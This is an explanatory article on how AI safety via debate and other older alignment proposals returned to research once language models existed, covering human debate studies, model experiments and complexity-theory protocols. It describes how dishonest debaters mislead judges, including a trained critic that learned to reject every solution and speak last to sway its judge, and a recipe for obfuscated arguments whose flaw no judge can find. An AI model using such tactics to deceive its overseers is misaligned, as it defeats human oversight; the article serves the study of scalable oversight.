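# Revivals of dormant AI alignment proposals in the language-model era

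## What makes an alignment proposal dormant, and what counts as a revival?

An alignment proposal is a stated method or design meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what its overseers intend. Researchers wrote many of these between about 2012 and 2021, mostly for systems that nobody could yet build. Some then attracted little further work for a time, and some of those returned to the research literature once capable language models existed. How many returned, and whether "returned" is the right word, depends on what one counts as work. In at least one case, researchers were running studies throughout a period that looks inactive at first glance.

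*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines alignment in the usual sense, as the task of ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. An alignment proposal is a suggested way to do this. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) evaluated each proposal by whether we would like a system that pursued its training objective (outer alignment), whether training would produce a system that pursues that objective (inner alignment), whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the procedure without losing that lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. The last two criteria are needed because a proposal could otherwise pass by producing a system that is safe but does nothing useful. Hubinger warned that he had chosen which version of each proposal to describe, and that the inventors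 might not endorse his choices. The same caution applies to any claim that an old proposal has returned, since one name can cover several designs.

### Language models, human feedback and scalable oversight

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages, including pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, which yields a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model for particular uses. Pre-training does not aim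 at truth as such. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, points out that people often say false things, so the likeliest continuation of a text is not always the true one.

Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of post-training, people say which outputs they prefer, and training rewards the model for producing similar ones. Human time is expensive, so developers can train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions in place of human judgements most of the time. This method works only to the extent that people can tell better outputs from worse ones.

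*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task by how well a person can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others but can still judge the result, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In the third kind, a person cannot tell whether the answer is right even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow.

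Scalable oversight means methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable system. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of aligning a model's training with a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Unlimited human attention would solve the first problem but not the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists methods such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having several capable systems debate, but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

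### Proposals for systems that nobody could build

The older proposals concerned machines that could argue, plan or answer hard questions better than people. No such machines existed to test the proposals on, so researchers relied on argument, toy models, and people playing the machines' parts.

Hubinger's comparison consists entirely of argument. His first entry combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools, which are used to inspect what goes on inside a model. He thought the tools were unlikely to catch a model that was actively trying to deceive them. His guess was reasonable, but in 2020 nobody had such a model to test the tools on, so readers could not check whether he was right.

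*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) provides a simple example. An oracle AI is a system restricted to answering questions, and Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a clever enough oracle could still manipulate people through its answers. They proposed, among other remedies, rewarding the oracle only on random occasions when nobody reads the answer and an automatic check scores it against what later happens. The oracle then can't earn a reward by manipulating its readers, because it earns nothing for answers that people read.

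The experiment illustrating the design used a very small network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit being predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle announced 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions nobody saw but not for public ones, as the design implies, because the network was learning what would happen if its prediction stayed hidden. The incentive therefore worked as intended in this small setting. However, the network had no way to manipulate anybody, and the experiment could not test whether a very capable system would find a way around the arrangement.

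Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. They wanted debates in ordinary language but wrote that dialogue models were still far from human performance. They ran one small test on images of handwritten digits and left the other experiments to future work.

The third method, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued for in February 2019, was to replace the AI agents in an experiment with people. Safety researchers at the time often limited themselves to simple tasks in video games, robotics or gridworlds (tiny test environments laid out on a grid), but problems with human judgement might appear only in realistic settings, such as a conversation about a question of values. Using people would allow experiments in those settings anyway. Researchers in human-computer interaction already had a version of this, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which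 a hidden person plays the machine. In the safety version, everyone would know that a person was playing it.

It is debatable how much such a study shows about machines. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, gave a good reason to take the results seriously. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to be lazy and wrong. A reward based on lay opinion should fail in the same way for an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics. The team also hoped that a mechanism that reliably got honest answers from human experts could later be used to train machines. That inference looks shakier, since a trained model may persuade a judge in ways no human debater would think of.

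### Three kinds of work that can stop separately

Work on a proposal can be divided by method into theory, human studies and experiments on models. Theory covers proofs, formal models and arguments about what a proposal can or cannot guarantee. Human studies put people in the roles that the proposal gives to AI systems. Experiments on models run all or part of the proposal on trained systems. Any one of these kinds of work can go dormant while the others continue.

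A proposal is dormant during a period when it gets little or no new published work of a named kind. The definition is limited to published work because nobody outside a company can see what its staff tried and never wrote up. Unless the kind of work is named, a claim of dormancy is usually either false or too vague to check. Citation counts, the usual way to measure delayed recognition in science, don't distinguish between the three kinds.

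Debate shows why the definition of dormancy matters. OpenAI announced the idea on May 3, 2018, in *AI safety via debate*, along with a web interface for trying it out. Someone who looked only for experiments with capable language models would find none for several years afterwards, and might wrongly conclude that the idea had been dropped.

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people, using expert debaters to stand in for highly capable AI and short, tricky physics problems as the questions. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes per debate, and they kept rewriting the rules as the dishonest side found ways around them. In a follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix, which was that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal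 error that is very hard to locate. This important theoretical result came out of the human studies. Hubinger included debate among his eleven proposals in May 2020, and in April 2021 the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, about debate.

After 2018, debate had human studies, theoretical criticism and public discussion, but no experiments on capable models. Calling it dormant without qualification ignores some of the most useful work on it.

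The three strands remained distinct. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports experiments on models. For the human experiments in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. Theorists kept looking for protocols that cope with the hard-to-find error, in work that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published.

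Revival lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated return event. Both must be stated because the lag can vary widely with the events chosen. If Anthropic's autumn 2023 update counts as the return of debate, the lag is more than five years from OpenAI's announcement but less than four from the end of the 2019 human studies. Both figures are correct, and a different return event would give another.

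### What a revival has to have

A revival is new, sustained work on a proposal after dormancy. For a particular case to qualify, three things should hold.

The core claim of the old proposal has to be recognisable in the new work. Irving and colleagues stated the core claim of debate as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An experiment in which a judge hears two opposed debaters can provide evidence about that claim, but one in which several models discuss a problem and vote on the answer can't, even if its authors call it "debate". This condition gets harder to apply the more the new version differs from the old one, and careful readers will sometimes disagree.

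A revival also requires a gap in some identifiable kind of work. Without one, the later work merely continues research that never stopped.

A revival also requires sustained new work. Several groups working on the same question over some years is clearly enough. A single paper that cites an old idea and leads to no further work is only a mention, though there is no sharp line between these cases.

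Researchers can revive a proposal without knowing about it, since arriving at the same idea independently also brings it back into use. Those who revived debate did know about the earlier work. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* traces the idea to the 2018 paper, and the speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the same agenda, described it as a fork of a longer-standing series of ideas.

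Revival depends on what researchers are doing, so a revived proposal also doesn't have to work or have users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes better debate protocols among its research frontiers, yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production.

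Three cases supply most of the evidence:

- AI safety via debate (2018) would train two AI systems by having them argue before a judge, and researchers began testing it on capable language models only after a period of human studies and theory.
- Oracle AI and tool AI (2012) would limit a system to answering questions or to displaying options for a person to act on, and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI (2023 to 2026) returns to that kind of restriction with a predictor that estimates what is true and does not pursue outcomes.
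- Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK (2021), is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer, and researchers have carried it on by training small classifiers, called probes, to read a model's internal activations.

ELK may well fail the second condition. EleutherAI credits Paul Christiano and his organisation ARC with identifying the problem, and describes its own project as building on a method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding what a model represents as true. One group seems to have continued another's work without an obvious gap. If the dates confirm this, research on ELK never stopped but continued with different methods, and ELK belongs in the comparison mainly as a check on the other two cases.

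## How did debate between AI systems return to experiment?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Most later experiments skipped the training and had people, or already trained language models, argue a question once before a judge. A correct decision by the judge is encouraging, but training is a harder test because it gives the debaters thousands of chances to learn what misleads the judge. Experiments that train language models to debate and let them choose what to argue for appeared only in 2026.

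### The method of 2018

The game that Irving and colleagues described goes as follows:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
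5. The winner gains what the loser loses (a zero-sum reward), and training adjusts each agent to win more often.

The agents would normally be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did at Go. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model can stand in for the human judge most of the time. After training, the user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate. That answer should be honest because dishonest answers kept losing debates during training.

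A single debate transcript proves little. Barnes explained on AXRP that a win for one side is evidence for its answer only if the other side was competent and raised the important criticisms.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate ended there. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer partway through loses. The judge sees only one line of argument out of an enormous number, with no comparison of beaches or temperatures, and can trust it only because each agent had a strong incentive to attack the weakest point in the other's case. An analogy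 with complexity theory suggests that such short debates could in principle settle very large questions.

Both agents in this game can defend the same true answer, so neither has to lie. Experimenters have usually assigned one side a wrong answer anyway, starting with Irving and colleagues, who reasoned that if an honest agent beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well would become honest.

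### Reading a digit from four pixels

Debate is meant for agents more capable than their judge, which is hard to arrange when the available systems are weaker than people. Irving and colleagues addressed this by giving the agents information that the judge couldn't see, using greater knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. Much of the later work on debate did the same.

In their experiment the judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few inked pixels chosen at random. The two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them. The judge's accuracy, averaged over who moved first, was:

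| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures people usually quote, in the last column, come from debates in which the liar had to name its digit at the start. The honest player then knew which wrong answer it had to rule out and could pick its pixels accordingly. The scoring was still generous to the liar, which won if any of the nine possible lies would have succeeded. When the liar could wait, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for it, and debate added 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

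Only the judge in this experiment was trained. The players were a search procedure that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. Quanta Magazine later described the experiment as a contest between models before a weaker model, which suggests more learning than there was. The experiment shows how near-perfect players would fare against this judge, but not whether training could produce such players. Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules were the cause, since a player could reveal only inked pixels and so could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have ink.

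They also built a version for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language. Each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob claims that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit, until the two disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal. The team found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had only played it informally.

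### Human debates at OpenAI, and who carried on

Some early work took place outside OpenAI. Kovařík showed in 2019 how to train an image classifier by debate, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models debate formally.

In the same year, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people. They had planned a fairly conventional study in which debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters and online workers would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They gave up this plan after debates failed to work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

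Liars could dodge questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them, or repeating their own most attractive point. The team responded with a stricter format in which each side breaks its case into a few claims, the other side objects, and the next round deals with only one of the objections. Liars then turned to ambiguous terms. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, where a liar could use "the iceberg" to include the air in one round and exclude it in another.

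The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement at issue. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't pick whichever reading became convenient and has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. Saving a copy is easy with a program, but with people the researchers had to approximate it, for instance by having teams of two play against each other.

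The team also tried debates about a text that the judge could see only through short quotations. They preferred physics puzzles, partly because these make the judge deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as a real overseer of advanced AI would have to. Researchers in New York later returned to debates about hidden texts.

Better rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity but not with long arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano began looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from its training data without verifying each case by debate. They expected to learn more about this from machine-learning experiments or theory than from human debates, which gave them a reason to stop the debates.

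By April 2021 Barnes, still at OpenAI, was no longer working on debate, and Christiano had left to start a research organisation. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he led a team on scalable alignment. When Filan (2022) asked him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* what had happened to debate, Irving said he was still working on it and building up towards it. Barnes had said only that her own work on debate had ended, and neither she nor Irving described debate as paused.

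In July 2022, Irving had only parts of a debate system to show. One was GopherCite, a language model that backs its claims with quotations from sources. He wanted it because a debate has to end in facts that the judge can check, and the facts that every judge already knows can settle only a limited range of questions. Another project used one language model to write questions that would make a second give bad answers. He had also changed his mind about the judge, who stays silent until the end in the 2018 version. He now thought it obvious that judges must be able to ask questions and say what they currently believe, so that a debater can correct a misunderstanding before the judge decides.

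Four years after the proposal, its first author was still working on it but had not yet run it in full on language models. He had not built long debates with several rounds, and he told Filan that most of the major uncertainties remained.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

The best-known experiments of the next few years came from New York University (NYU), and at first people again filled all the roles. The experiments were a form of sandwiching, an approach to testing oversight that Ajeya Cotra described in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the system has more relevant knowledge than its supervisors but no more than some group of experts. The supervisors try to get correct answers from the system using the method being tested, and the results are then checked against the experts' answers. This lets researchers test an oversight method today, even though it is meant for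 a future in which no expert could check the results.

The NYU group used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Skimming or searching for keywords isn't enough to answer the questions, so anyone who has read the story can play the expert to a judge who hasn't.

Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022, and neither found a benefit from debate. People who knew a passage wrote arguments for a right answer and for a wrong one, and judges who had not read the passage in full tried to choose between the answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second round in which the writers responded to each other. The judges worked from arguments written in advance and could not question anybody, so the design lacked most of what the OpenAI team had come to think necessary.

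Michael and colleagues changed this in 2023. Debaters who had read the story now held an open conversation with a judge who could see only the excerpts they chose to quote. At the end, the judge stated a confidence level, such as 75% for answer A, and then found out whether the answer was right. Students debated and judged for several hours a week over several months. Samuel Bowman, who pursued this agenda with collaborators at NYU and Anthropic, said in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that "cookies and praise" replaced the reward a model would get.

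The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who must defend an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where one model makes its case to one person. With debate, judges reached about 84% accuracy in the later stages of the study, roughly 10 percentage points more than with consultancy. Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies. In a debate, the opponent asks most of the awkward questions that the judge would otherwise have to think of alone.

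Bowman found the 84% both reassuring and worrying. After months of practice, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, and he saw no easy way to reduce that share. The 84% also fell short of the OpenAI team's 90% target, though that target applied to different questions.

Bowman's group had used human debaters because language models could barely handle the stories until shortly before. By late 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan was leading debate trials with Claude 2 at Anthropic. Each side wrote one long argument and never replied to the other. The judge was another copy of Claude 2, trained on the correct verdicts. The researchers optimised the debaters to win, partly by reinforcement learning and partly by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that swayed the judge most.

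The debaters gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a lead of that size means winning about 64% of the time. The judge's accuracy also rose, so the system became more truthful even as the dishonest side got better at arguing. According to Bowman, the absolute scores were still not great. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from debate, because training alternated between the judge and the debaters.

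In February 2024, Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. They assigned the debaters' positions and used existing models without training them to debate. Language-model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% accurate with neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue for.

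### Why a hidden passage favours debate

These gains are real, but they are easier to get when the judge cannot see the story. The judge then mainly lacks facts. An adviser who has to defend the wrong answer will avoid quoting the sentence that refutes it, so the judge may never learn that the sentence exists. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to quote it, and the judge can rely on the quotation because it is genuine. Debate may therefore help simply by showing the judge the decisive sentence, without helping anyone reason about it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and count the results of Parrish and Khan as evidence for this.

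Another practical limit is that debaters quote from the story in every turn, so in a long enough debate the judge ends up with the whole story and can ignore the debaters. Partly for this reason, Bowman's collaborators built GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with PhD-level training. Scientists from other fields do poorly on these questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more, so a judge would lack expertise that a single quotation can't supply.

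In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended debate experiments beyond hidden texts to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. They had weak language models judge stronger ones, with consultancy as the main comparison. In many of these tasks, the judge could see the whole problem but lacked the ability to solve it. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in these tasks, and Elasky and colleagues describe the effects as weak or null where the judge had all the information.

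Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline. When half of the advisers must defend an answer they would never have given, the method looks worse than it would in ordinary use, where a model usually recommends what it takes to be right. Kenton and colleagues addressed part of this problem by letting one debater choose its position and making the other oppose it. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the lone adviser also chooses which answer to defend. Debate has to outperform this version to justify the extra resources it uses.

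Training continued on a small scale. *Empirical Progress on Debate* also covers work in which debaters built on Meta's Llama models practised against themselves. Judges became more accurate afterwards.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Rahman and colleagues returned to human judges in work presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They had AI systems argue about contested factual claims on Covid-19 and climate change before judges who already held views on those subjects. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. The result bears on a worry Irving and colleagues raised in 2018, that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Stories from QuALITY can't test this because judges have no prior opinions about them.

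In the same year, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues published a more detailed test in which nothing was hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win, so neither has to argue against its own assessment. The baseline, open consultancy, was the same setup without the critic.

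The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, chosen because a computer can check the answers. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table also shows, for the correct verdicts that the team reviewed, how often the judge did some checking of its own.

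| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
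| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs and did nothing for the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that debate tended to help when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones more reliably than the judge could on its own. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had no such advantage, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. The models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this could not explain why only three gained.

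The judges in those pairs also checked solutions less often once a critic appeared. The drop was steep for gpt-oss-20B and smaller for Qwen3-4B, which still did some checking in about half of the reviewed verdicts. When they didn't check, they tended to summarise what the two sides had said. Judges in the successful pairs verified objections, for instance by working through the input that was supposed to break the program. They improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. That is the more valuable correction if the verdicts are to serve as rewards, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to reason badly.

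The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy. Giving consultancy a second independent adviser, to match debate's extra computing power, did not close the gap on the programming tasks. Debate helped the most capable pairs, and five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general capability. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

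Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response, its verdicts agreed with those from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairs. Without rebuttals, the process is closer to a referee's report than to a debate. Irving would perhaps not object to that, since he told Filan in 2022 that debate in the most general sense is just models critiquing themselves. But the experiment measured only single verdicts by finished models, so rebuttals might still be worthwhile in training.

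### Training the debaters

Preliminary runs in 2026 came closer to the 2018 method. A small team used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics to train two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model. One copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debate without seeing the official answers, and its verdict determined both rewards. The debate ended with the critique in the shorter version, while the longer version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

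The team measured how often the proposed solutions were correct, because in practice the user would see only the proposal. They compared debate with two baselines. The expected floor was consultancy, in which the judge rewarded a proposer that faced no critic. For the ceiling, they rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers, which is possible in mathematics but not in the subjects debate is meant for. Accuracy rose in all the runs, and both versions of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling, as predicted. The differences disappeared when the team replaced the Llama judge with the same Qwen model that was debating. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add little.

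Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof whether or not anything was wrong with it. In the longer version, it would first say that the solution appeared correct, then reject it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. This tactic swayed the Llama judge, whose verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly.

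Oddly, the proposals kept improving. The team's explanation is that a proposer likely to be rejected still does best by offering its strongest solution. A critic like this might be tolerable if only the proposal matters, but it is more worrying if the aim is honesty, because half of the system has learned to mislead the judge.

The team blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and let the critic speak last. The critic therefore had no reason to concede that a correct solution was correct. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree, and the two sides wrote their speeches simultaneously. Earlier work had also pointed to an advantage in speaking last. In the 2018 digit game, the honest player won 90.4% of the six-pixel games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. In 2019 the OpenAI team had both debaters write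 at the same time, partly to remove such effects. The obvious repairs are simultaneous final statements and a penalty for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious. The team did not know whether such repairs would add up to a sound set of rules or whether a subtler trick would follow each one.

The researchers acknowledged several limits to the evidence. The curves come from a single random seed, so another run might look different. They had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, which could account for some of debate's lead, and they declined to claim that one method is better than another. Mathematics is also much more clearly defined than the open-ended research tasks they care about. They estimated that a run of 100 steps cost about $250, so repeating the experiment would be cheap.

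They had also not yet compared their critic with one that stays fixed while the proposer learns. Unpublished work by colleagues suggested that a fixed critic may do better in similar settings. If that holds up, the adversarial training that motivated debate may add little or even do harm.

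## Can the theory of debate cope with arguments whose flaw nobody can find?

An experiment on debate measures how well judges do on a particular set of questions. We can't learn much from it about arguments far too long for anyone to read, which are where debate is most needed. Theorists study that case with proofs about idealised debaters. Their results are encouraging for arguments whose conclusions would stand despite a few mistakes, but discouraging for long chains in which every step has to be correct.

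### Twenty rounds for a million numbers

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, a fast but limited program replaces the human judge. Alone, the program can settle only questions it can solve quickly. With one debater supplying evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers it can quickly check. Each further exchange of argument and reply lets it settle harder questions. If longer questions are allowed longer debates, and both debaters play perfectly, then for any problem in the class PSPACE, some such program can settle it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

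Suppose the question is how many primes there are among the first 2<sup>20</sup> numbers, about a million. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it the same way. After 20 rounds, one number is left. The judge has only had to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range would add only one more round.

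Bob has a much harder job, because in every round he has to know which half Alice miscounted. For very large ranges, no real computer could work this out. Irving and colleagues said openly that their theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power and limited only the judge. They called the argument an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Barnes and Christiano extended the result to a still larger class of problems by adding cross-examination, again assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. They had hoped real debaters would not need unlimited power, because a trained model might represent a huge problem compactly and unpack only the parts the judge had to see. By the end of 2020 they thought this was too optimistic.

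### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument that depends on every step being true, and exactly one step is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to one in ten. Debate is meant to do better because Alice's opponent, Bob, can tell the judge where to look. But in an obfuscated argument, Bob knows only that the conclusion is false, so he can't say which step to check, and Alice may not know where the flaw is either.

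A machine could reread 1,000 steps, but rereading everything becomes hard when each step rests on 1,000 smaller ones and each of those on 1,000 more, which makes a billion.

Telling the judge to distrust any argument that Bob rejects on these grounds wouldn't work, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. The flawed argument has only one wrong step in 1,000, so the judge can't tell the two apart without checking a large share of the steps.

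Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a very large number that a quick test proves is not prime, without revealing its factors. The liar claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number. They did not think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They worried more about the physics arguments from their human debates, because those looked like honest arguments.

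Barnes and Christiano gave a simple recipe for building such an argument. Alice picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. She argues that the claim implies her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had studied.

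Honest arguments were also fragile. In the examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Experts frequently know an answer through concepts and experience that the judge doesn't share. When that knowledge is broken into steps a layperson can follow, it becomes a long argument in which even the expert may struggle to find an error. A model that has learned its own concepts from data would have the same problem.

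Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws. Most of the later theory develops one of these two conditions.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) took the first route. "Doubly-efficient" means that the protocol is efficient for the honest debater as well as the judge. In the protocol's simplest version, Alice writes out her entire reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the 1,000-step argument is written so that a person could judge every step directly, Bob finds the flaw by rereading all of it.

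The honest side is guaranteed to win even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and it does little more work than it takes to produce the argument. The number of human judgements does not grow with the argument's length. This makes precise the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for arguments of this kind.

Much depends on the assumptions that the debaters can predict very accurately how a person would judge any step and that the whole argument is short enough to write down. The second assumption removes obfuscation, but it also rules out the main attraction of the 2018 game, in which a debate followed one path through an argument too large to write out. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues listed the obfuscated-arguments problem among their open questions.

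They also covered judgements that people disagree about. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so this version needs a further condition. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most some small amount, the probability of reaching the final answer must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, and even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply millions of judgements for one disputed step. Proofs like this seldom try to keep their constants small, so "a constant number of judgements"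 can still mean a very large number.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the harder case, in which nobody writes out the whole argument. They first released the protocol in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
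3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low. That subclaim is the topic of the next round.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier probability and she correctly predicted the direction of the conflict. In the last round, his earlier probability is compared with human judgement instead. Bob loses the points Alice gains.

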